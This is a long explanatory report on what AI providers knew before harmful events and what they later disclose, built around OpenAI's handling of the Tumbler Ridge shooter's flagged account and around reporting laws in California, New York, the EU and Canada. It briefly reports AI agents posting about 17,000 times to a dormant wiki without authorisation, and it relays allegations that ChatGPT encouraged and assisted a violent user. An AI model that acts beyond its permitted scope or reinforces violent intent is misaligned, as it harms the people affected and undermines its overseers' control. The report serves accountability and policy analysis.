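# What AI companies knew before a harmful event, and what they should disclose afterwards

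## What counts as a warning sign, and when does a company "know" it?

Retrospective disclosure means revealing, after a harmful event, which warning signs a company had beforehand and what it did about them. This now matters for companies that run AI chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and some of them type in threats, plans and expressions of despair. A provider (the company that runs an AI system and holds the records of its use) stores much of that text and scans it for breaches of its rules. So when a user later shoots someone or dies by suicide, or when an AI system causes an accident, the provider may already have relevant records.

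In June 2025, OpenAI shut down the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and did not refer the matter to the police. The company's vice president of global policy confirmed this in a letter to Canada's minister for AI about two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026).

Her letter is an example of retrospective disclosure. It disclosed a pre-incident signal, which is information that a provider held before a harmful event and that bore on the chance of that event. A provider can hold a conversation on its servers without anyone having noticed it. The requirement that the information bore on the chance of the event is stricter, and excludes details that look sinister only afterwards, such as a question about a school's opening hours from a user who had written nothing else of note.

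### Signals about a user, a product and an organisation

The most familiar signals concern one user, such as a flag (an automatic mark that a conversation or account may break the provider's rules) or an earlier ban. A signal may not be visible in any single message. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's published account of how it handles threats of violence, notes that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations.

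Product signals suggest that a system tends to do something harmful, whoever is using it. Some come from the provider's own tests. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before release, and monitoring afterwards. Others come from outside the company, as complaints or earlier harms of the same kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers how the company meets safety laws, includes support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident.

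The same document lists "employee escalation", which can be an organisational signal, meaning a sign that the company was handling its warnings badly. Managers may have overruled staff who raised an alarm, or the alarm may never have reached anyone who could act. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits contain a disputed example. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column by a Korean lawyer, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the safety team recommended telling the police and that management chose only a ban. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. The plaintiffs also make a product claim, that GPT-4o was designed to accept and reinforce violent thinking.

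One episode can supply more than one kind of signal. In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had written roughly 17,000 posts to a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents' behaviour was a product signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relayed a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the behaviour for weeks and kept it hidden, which was an organisational signal. Later that month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing model behaviour that departs from what its makers intended, together with six reports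 on the previous six months. These reports show that a provider can disclose product signals before anyone is hurt.

The evidence for each kind of signal is found in different places. User signals are in chat logs and moderation records, and disclosing them exposes a user's private conversations. Product signals are in test reports and complaint counts, which a company can often publish without naming a user. Organisational signals are in emails, meeting notes and people's memories, and a company has the most reason to keep these quiet. A provider that discloses only what it knew about the user may therefore give a truthful account that omits the more damaging evidence.

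### From flag to referral

OpenAI's April 2026 account lets readers follow a user's case from start to finish. It describes decisions but contains little about record-keeping, so we have to infer some of what each step leaves on file.

Software does the first check for warning signs. OpenAI screens what users write and do with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. A hit produces a flag. At this point the record is probably just a score, a date and the text that triggered the flag, and parts of it can be deleted at different times. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, keeps the inputs and outputs of flagged chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Someone who asks about a five-year-old flag may therefore learn the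 score but not what the user wrote. Other text can be deleted much sooner. In its response to the New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI stated that it removes deleted conversations from its workplace versions of ChatGPT within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it. Access logs should show who opened the file and when, but OpenAI's account does not mention written reasons. Their absence would matter most for dismissed cases, because a reviewer who clears a conversation quickly has little cause to explain a decision that people will ask about if someone later dies.

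If a breach is serious enough, OpenAI revokes the user's access, may ban their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. A ban should leave a firmer record, with a date, the rule broken, the linked accounts and, if the user appeals, a second decision. But a record that someone broke the rules doesn't show that the company expected violence. According to O'Leary's letter, human reviewers of the Tumbler Ridge account had to decide both whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the account warranted a report to the police. They decided that the user had broken the policy but that the account didn't warrant a report.

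OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a "limited subset of cases" that show signs of serious real-world harm. Staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. This stage should produce the most useful document, a dated assessment of one person's risk.

The last step a provider can take is a referral, which means reporting a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's referral threshold is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company has changed how it applies that test. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss target, means and timing, and that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today. A company that cites "our threshold" in a disclosure therefore has to give the version in force at the time. Some deaths fall outside OpenAI's test.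 In an earlier account from 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police.

A completed referral may include only part of the record. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The farmer's lawyer, who denies the farmer's guilt, argues that investigators received his queries without ChatGPT's replies. A decision not to refer may leave no record unless someone writes it down, so 정 argues that providers should keep the reasons and the chain of approval in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

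Outsiders cannot yet judge how selective the process is, because OpenAI gave no total number of users or conversations to compare with the figure in Rijo's title, which covers July to September 2026. One in ten flagged users might meet the threshold, or one in ten thousand.

### Four senses of "the company knew"

After a harmful event, people ask whether the company knew. Because signals go through a review process, "knew" could mean that a machine recorded the signal, a person read it, someone judged it dangerous, or someone with authority decided what to do about it.

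An invented case shows how much the difference matters. On 3 March, a man tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt people at the warehouse that fired him. On 20 July, he stabs two of them. The table gives four versions of what happened between those dates and what the provider could truthfully disclose in each.

| How far the signal got | A truthful disclosure |
|---|---|
| A machine recorded it | Our software flagged one of his conversations on 3 March. No employee opened it before the attack. |
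| A person read it | A reviewer read the conversation on 5 March, took it for an outburst of anger and closed the case. |
| Someone judged it dangerous | A reviewer concluded on 5 March that he might attack someone and asked for an investigation. Nobody had begun one by 20 July. |
| Someone with authority decided | The head of investigations read the reviewer's assessment on 6 March, banned the account and decided against telling the police, because he had named no date or weapon. |

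"We had flagged this user" is true in all four versions. "We were not aware of a specific plan" could also pass as true in all four, but it would badly mislead anyone who heard it about the third. Each version also calls for a different inquiry. If nobody opened the flag, the inquiry should examine how many flags arrive and how many reviewers there are to read them. If a reviewer read the flag and closed it, the question is whether a competent person would have done the same. If the flag was escalated and nobody acted on it, the likely cause is staffing or management. If a manager weighed the case and declined to refer it, the question is whether the threshold for referral was right.

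The four senses do not always occur in that order. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A provider might therefore act on a signal that no employee has read, so ending a chat or pausing an account does not prove that a person knew. Authority can also come first. Executives who set a referral threshold in January have in effect decided every case that falls below it, and the reviewer who applies their rule in March may have no real choice. A full disclosure in the warehouse case would identify who wrote the rule as well as who applied it.

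Providers also hold some information that they know only in the sense that it is stored. O'Leary disclosed that OpenAI found a second account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker only after the attacker's name had become public. An honest statement about such an account gives both the date the data came in and the date someone connected it to the person.

### What sets it apart from warnings and incident reports

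A duty to warn is one of two obligations that are easy to confuse with retrospective disclosure. In the warehouse case, it would apply in March, when nobody can be sure what the man will do. The provider would have to predict what he will do and tell the police or the likely victims while that can still help. British Columbia is suing OpenAI on the basis of such a duty, but Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied it to an AI company.

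Incident reporting starts after the attack and establishes that it happened. The Next Web explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives a provider fifteen days after it "becomes aware" of serious harm to health to report it to public authorities. A provider could report the stabbing promptly and accurately without mentioning the conversation of 3 March.

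Retrospective disclosure is about that conversation and does not presuppose that anyone failed. A provider whose software flagged one angry message among millions can disclose that flag even if it broke no duty to warn, and one that called the police can disclose what it told them and when. Retrospectives are discretionary under the OpenAI governance framework. Staff investigate an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". They separately analyse whether any law requires an outside report.

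### Who receives a disclosure

A provider could give the same account of the warehouse case to six different audiences, and it would serve most of them poorly.

- Police may still be facing a live threat. They need names, linked accounts and whole conversations, replies included, within hours. They can also ask for data themselves. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for content and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, from police and other government agencies; the company disclosed data in 62 and 1 of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 146 and 28 requests for the first half of 2026.
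- A regulator is looking for patterns across many cases: how long flags wait, how often reviewers dismiss them, which threshold applied and what the provider has changed since. It can do most of this without knowing who the user was.
- A coroner, the official who in some countries inquires into a death without assigning legal blame, needs a dated sequence of what the person wrote, what the system replied, and who at the provider saw any of it.
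- Bereaved families need a plain account, ideally before they read one in the news, from a person who can answer questions. Many will want the conversations too. Those may contain things the dead person had chosen not to tell them, so a provider can't settle this by handing over everything.
- A court needs complete originals, internal messages among them, because the opposing side will test every line. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are demanding the chat logs and the records of OpenAI's internal decision, according to 정. O'Leary's letter, which she wrote for ministers, quoted nothing from the conversations and did not identify who had made the decision.
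- The public needs totals, the number of cases behind them, and examples with the names removed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, it has not committed to any particular measure, so the company will choose which figures appear.

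## How did OpenAI's knowledge before the Tumbler Ridge shooting become public?

OpenAI's employees read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT in June 2025, almost eight months before she killed eight people. During 2026, the police learned of this first, followed by newspaper readers, federal ministers and the courts. OpenAI and the people suing it still disagree about who decided not to call the police.

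### June 2025: a flag, a debate and a ban

OpenAI later confirmed that its abuse-detection systems had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, but concluded that it did not meet its threshold for referral. The company banned the account.

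About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who decided against it. The Decoder writes that management did, while Fortune (2026) writes that the employees did. The difference may only reflect loose paraphrasing, but OpenAI and the families now dispute the same point in court.

After OpenAI banned the user, she opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not catch her.

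### The ten days after the attack

On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI met a British Columbia government representative the day after the shooting and did not mention the account, according to a provincial statement reported in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). The two sides had arranged the meeting weeks earlier to discuss a possible OpenAI office in Canada. On 12 February, OpenAI asked the province for an RCMP contact, and the province's director of policing put the two in touch. According to the province, OpenAI told nobody in government that it might hold evidence about the shootings.

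OpenAI's silence on 11 February may not have been concealment. The company would have needed the attacker's name before it could search for her accounts, and the people it sent to discuss office space may never have heard of a ban from the previous June. The request on 12 February is harder to excuse this way. By then somebody at OpenAI evidently had a reason to call the police, but the company asked the government for a contact without giving that reason. OpenAI could still defend that choice, because the RCMP was running the murder investigation and a company with evidence had good grounds to give it only to the police.

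RCMP Staff Sergeant Kris Clark later confirmed in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* that OpenAI had contacted the police after the shooting. He also said investigators were reviewing devices, social media and online activity. So the police probably had some of OpenAI's information for about a week before the public knew it existed.

The public found out on Friday 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal published its report. By that evening, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) had the company's confirmation of the flag and the ban, and AP had its admission that it had considered a referral. The Journal also reported how many employees were involved and that they disagreed, which outsiders could have learned only from someone who knew about the company's deliberations. It is unclear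 whether OpenAI would have gone public without the report. It had told the police, and it could have argued that an open investigation required it to keep quiet.

Within a day, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and confirmed that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies. The orders were urgent because providers delete some records on a fixed schedule.

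### The letter of 26 February

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on Tuesday 24 February. He and three other ministers came away disappointed. According to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, Solomon said that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures" and that the meeting had not covered the details of the shooting because the police were still investigating it.

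Two days later O'Leary sent Solomon her letter, which went beyond what OpenAI had confirmed on 20 February. In it she disclosed the attacker's second account, which OpenAI had found after the attacker's name became public and then passed to the police. This appears to be the only major fact in the case that OpenAI disclosed before a journalist or a plaintiff did, though it did so under pressure from four ministers. She also said that OpenAI had loosened its referral threshold, and that under the new threshold it would refer the account it had banned.

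O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. The promise of a direct contact addressed a problem from 12 February, when the company had to ask a provincial government how to reach the RCMP.

Her disclosures were about the user. She did not write about ChatGPT's replies, which would have been a product signal, or about the argument among the staff, which was an organisational signal. A week later, OpenAI had still not shared the conversations or ChatGPT's replies with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

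### How the referral threshold changed

By O'Leary's account, the company looked for "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 and did not find it. Under the revised criteria, the question is whether there is an "imminent and credible risk". A reviewer can judge that a person poses such a risk even if their messages contain no plan setting out who, how and when. In the warehouse example, the head of investigations applied something like the old test by declining to call the police because the man had named no date or weapon.

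Both versions contain the word "imminent", which is odd because the attack came almost eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police today, then either the conversations suggested that violence would come much sooner than it did, or the company now uses "imminent" to include dangers with no expected date. Police receiving such a referral would want to know whether the conversations suggested violence soon.

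OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account to the police is still a concession. It means that the user's messages were alarming enough to justify a referral under a rule the company considers reasonable. The reviewers may nonetheless have correctly applied the rule they had. The people who made the statement also knew what the user went on to do, so it is a poor guide to how a reviewer would have treated the same account among many others on an ordinary day.

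The date of the change affects whether OpenAI missed a chance to refer the account to police before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which puts the start of the work before the attack. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company did not answer when asked exactly when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect in November 2025, for example, OpenAI already had a stored record of an account that met them before the shooting, but it would have noticed only by reviewing old cases. If they took effect only after 10 February, OpenAI did not miss that chance, but "several months ago" would give a misleading impression of when it had changed its practice.

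Eby called the changes "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge". He wanted a national minimum standard for reporting, arguing that companies face no apparent consequences for missing thresholds they set themselves. The next day, Solomon complained in a statement carried by Global News that OpenAI had given no detailed plan for carrying out its commitments.

OpenAI made a case for a narrow reporting threshold as soon as the story broke. In Q107's report, the company argues that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example when police turn up unannounced. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a low, mandatory reporting standard would damage privacy, and that he sees little difference between scanning chatbot conversations for the police and scanning people's email. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that the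 comparison fails because chatbots are built to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point is a good reason to examine the chatbot's replies, but a weaker reason to report more users, because a flattering reply makes a user's words more dangerous only if it makes the user more likely to act.

### The promised review of earlier cases

The looser threshold might also cover people whom OpenAI had cleared under the stricter one. Solomon raised this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a video call on 4 March. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quotes the minister as saying that he asked the company to apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged, and that Altman confirmed it was doing so. According to Solomon's statement, as reported by CKOM, the aim was to find out whether OpenAI had "missed" other incidents and to make sure that it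 reported them promptly to the RCMP.

An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman had discussed stronger referral criteria and ways to take better account of "country and community context", but did not specifically confirm the review. The evidence for the public promise is therefore the minister's statement, which leaves the review's scope unclear. "Previously flagged cases" could mean every violent-content flag in Canada, or only the accounts that a human reviewer considered referring but did not.

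Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine a report that OpenAI was to write on its new systems for spotting high-risk users and repeat offenders. By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on its own report, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026). But the institute could not learn from the protocols alone how reviewers had applied them to particular people. For that it would need the case files, or at least the number of old cases OpenAI reopened in its retroactive review and the number it then sent to the police. Those numbers would also show whether the June 2025 decision was unusual or typical under the old rule.

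### The apology and the dispute over who decided

In April, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune reported that a spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter. Altman's "we" does not identify who decided against alerting the police. Careful people may have followed a rule that turned out to be too strict, or people who understood the danger may have asked for a call to the police and been refused by their superiors.

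Lawsuits have also made allegations about what OpenAI knew, and these have become more specific over time. On 9 March the parents of a badly injured girl sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court. According to Fortune (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan an attack. Seven more cases followed in the United States in April. In response to the US cases, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2026) that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

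On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in a San Francisco federal court. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The plaintiffs say the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation. One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. According to Claims Journal (2026), the alleged motive was to protect the company's reputation.

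Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false. In his statement to Bond, he said that Lehane had no part in "our original referral decision", that the investigators do not report to Lehane, and that political and public-relations considerations play no role. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon.

Kwon's denial is firm about Lehane, but in the passages that Bond quotes, he does not identify who made the decision, address Altman's alleged part in it, or say whether the investigators recommended a referral. The last omission matters most, because a recommendation would mean that someone at OpenAI judged the user dangerous and someone with more authority, in whatever department, disagreed. If the investigators made no such recommendation, O'Leary's account holds up, in which reviewers looked for a plan, found none and applied the rule.

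Neither side has made much evidence public yet. The complaint that names Lehane does so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but cannot prove first-hand. British Columbia, which sued in the same court on 21 September, also alleges that reviewers recommended a referral and that the company's leaders rejected it. But the province's lawyers are in close contact with the victims' Vancouver law firm, so this allegation adds less support than it seems to. The Journal's report is stronger evidence on this point because it came out before anyone had sued. The Decoder's summary of that report also says management made the decision, but it is only a summary, and Fortune's reads differently. Based on what is public, some employees likely wanted to call the police but did not make the decision. The claim that a public-relations team overruled them rests on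 the plaintiffs' word.

The province goes further and claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Whether it could have depends on what officers would have done with a referral in June 2025, and on whether the effects would have lasted until the following February. Neither can be determined from OpenAI's internal records.

### What the police received and the province did not

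When Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced the province's lawsuit, she said the government had asked OpenAI for the attacker's conversations and the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she added (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

British Columbia's privacy commissioner had a similar experience. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the commissioner wrote to OpenAI in February, after the first media reports, to ask about its policies and practices and the attacker's specific interactions with its products. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and, in September, ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review that order.

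The police, by contrast, seem to have had the company's help. OpenAI approached them, gave them the second account when it found it, and promised further co-operation, which Solomon's office acknowledged after the Ottawa meeting. This doesn't contradict Sharma, because a company can co-operate with a criminal investigation while refusing the same records to a government that may sue it. Most corporate lawyers would advise it to do so. That advice does less to explain OpenAI's response to the privacy commissioner, who was asking as a regulator and had started months before the province announced its lawsuit in July.

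OpenAI's position on where the dispute belongs is also awkward. In September it asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to try them, partly because many of the witnesses and records were there. By the end of October it was in a British Columbia court resisting an order to hand over records. The two positions are legally compatible, since a company can accept a court's authority and still dispute a regulator's, but families in Tumbler Ridge probably see little difference.

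Sharma learned from a Mother Jones article what the conversations allegedly contained. Three days after she announced the lawsuit, she told reporters that the article had shocked her, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Mother Jones published another article in November. Together, the articles portray a chatbot that encouraged and assisted the user when it should have discouraged her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the November article relies on several unnamed sources.

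### What each channel revealed

| Channel | What came out | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statements and letters | The flag, the human review, the ban, the second account and the looser threshold | The conversations, the staff debate, the name of the person who decided and the date the threshold changed |
| The leak to the Wall Street Journal | The debate among about a dozen employees, and the general subject of the chats | The second account, which OpenAI disclosed six days later |
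| Police | OpenAI's approach to them after the attack | What OpenAI gave them |
| Magazine reports | Alleged parts of the conversations, with ChatGPT's replies | The identity of the sources |
| Lawsuits | An alleged recommendation to call the police, the executives said to have overruled it, and Kwon's reply about who reports to whom | Proof of who made the decision |

In its statements, OpenAI disclosed the most about its rules and the least about its own conduct. Almost all the potentially embarrassing information about its June 2025 decision came from the leak or the lawsuits, whose claims are also the hardest for outsiders to check. The police had the earliest access but the least reason to publish, because they had a criminal investigation to protect.

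The user's conversations with ChatGPT are due to become public on 8 December, with some redactions, under a court order that The Canadian Press reported on 5 December. They should show how alarming the user's messages were and how ChatGPT answered them. To learn whether the investigators asked for the police to be called, a court would need the messages that OpenAI's employees sent one another in June 2025.

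## What do AI incident-reporting laws require companies to reveal?

OpenAI told police, ministers and reporters what it had known about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, though no AI incident-reporting law clearly required it to. Lawmakers in California, New York, the European Union and Canada have written or proposed rules on what AI companies must report about dangerous events. Most of these rules would not require a report on a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, and only the EU's would require companies to disclose much of what they had noticed beforehand.

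The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

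The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains the rules for the general-purpose models in more detail.

Canada's proposal, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), is not yet law. The government introduced it on 10 June, and members of Parliament debated it in October. The heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass, but its wording may change.

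| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: most capable general-purpose models | Canada: Bill C-34, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A serious incident, such as a death that a model directly or indirectly leads to | No incident trigger; companies file a periodic safety plan |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from deciding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; 10 for a death | Left to regulations |
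| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the same for 24-hour reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new Digital Safety Commission, with a version for the public |
| Required content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Chain of events, the model's role, root cause, response, and related patterns | Risk assessments, criteria for telling the police (if any), number and circumstances of referrals, research findings |
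| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised state summary each year from 2027 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Public version leaves out the circumstances of referrals and may leave out trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher; more for offences such as misleading the Commission |

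The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. Both states fine only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a liable company's annual revenue. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

### California and New York: catastrophes only

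Take a banned user whose case has the same facts as Tumbler Ridge, from the June ban to the eight deaths the following February. California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result. The attacker had only an ordinary account, so this clause does not apply.
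- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This is the clause that might seem to fit a mass shooting, but it does not.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. Neither state defines loss of control.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Here the user evaded the ban and the model deceived nobody.

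A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The attack caused eight deaths and two dozen injuries, which is below the casualty threshold, though a lawyer could reasonably argue that the threshold applies to the harm an attack could have caused. The attack would still not qualify, even if it had killed sixty people, because encouraging a person who then uses a gun is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers.

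The families' best argument would be that this was a loss of control, since a chatbot that breaks its maker's policy by urging violence is, in a sense, out of control. I don't expect this argument to succeed, because the neighbouring clauses cover stolen models and models that deceive their makers, and a chatbot that flatters a violent user is closer to a badly designed product.

The 24-hour rule requires a developer to warn the police within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. A frightening conversation with a chatbot is not a critical safety incident, even if the danger is imminent, so the rule does not cover it.

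Even when a report is due, the company doesn't have to reveal much about what came before the incident. Neither state requires the report to include earlier flags, complaints or staff warnings, and a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a regulator enforcing the deadline would have to find out who learned what in those first days, but would have no similar reason to look at the months before.

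Both states use other requirements to collect some of what companies knew beforehand. Large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. After a catastrophe, an investigator could compare these dated documents with what happened. The summaries contain product signals about the most serious risks, but nothing about individual users.

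Earlier drafts would have covered more near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's first version covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as quoted in the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. A spokesman for the bill's author told the paper that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The final act repealed that version. Of the four kinds of incident, only a model deceiving its developer now counts even if no harm occurred. The states therefore have fewer ways to learn about a dangerous pattern before someone gets hurt.

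### The European Union: deaths a model "indirectly" leads to

The EU's definition covers even a single death if an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" directly or indirectly leads to it, in wording quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It also covers serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment.

Two duties in the EU AI Act use this definition. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for such systems. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so Article 73 would probably not apply to the banned user's case. Article 55 is more relevant because it covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the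 AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The code of practice, published in 2025, requires some retrospective disclosure, chiefly of signals from the product. Its list of "relevant information" goes back further in time than the American lists. A provider must report the chain of events that led to the incident and a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any failure of safeguards. It must also report patterns it detected after release that seem connected with the incident, including data on near misses. For example, if it had detected its chatbot encouraging other violent users before the incident, it would have to report that pattern.

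If the shooting had happened in France, and the user had only confided violent thoughts that the chatbot discouraged, the model would not have led to the deaths. The provider's staff may have made a terrible decision by not calling the police, but the definition covers incidents and malfunctions of an AI system and does not mention staff decisions. If the chatbot had encouraged the user or helped with the plan, "indirectly" would probably cover it, and the code requires only a reasonable suspicion of a link. Cases between these two leave much room for dispute. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

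The duty to report therefore depends on the content of conversations that, at first, only the provider can read. A company that interprets its chatbot's replies generously can conclude that it does not have to report, and the regulator may never learn that a report might have been due. If the company does report, the code does not expressly require it to name the employees who read the June flag or explain why they did not refer the user.

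The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may reassure a company worried about its regulator, but it helps less if the company faces lawsuits, since the facts in a report can be damaging without any admission.

### Canada: how many referrals, but not how many refusals

MediaPolicy.ca reported that Marc Miller, the minister responsible for Bill C-34, cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting when he defended the bill before the committee. But the bill's chatbot provisions would not require a company to report such a shooting to the new regulator. Four clauses come closest to requiring it.

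Section 51 would require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. It would apply during the conversation and would not require the company to tell anyone.

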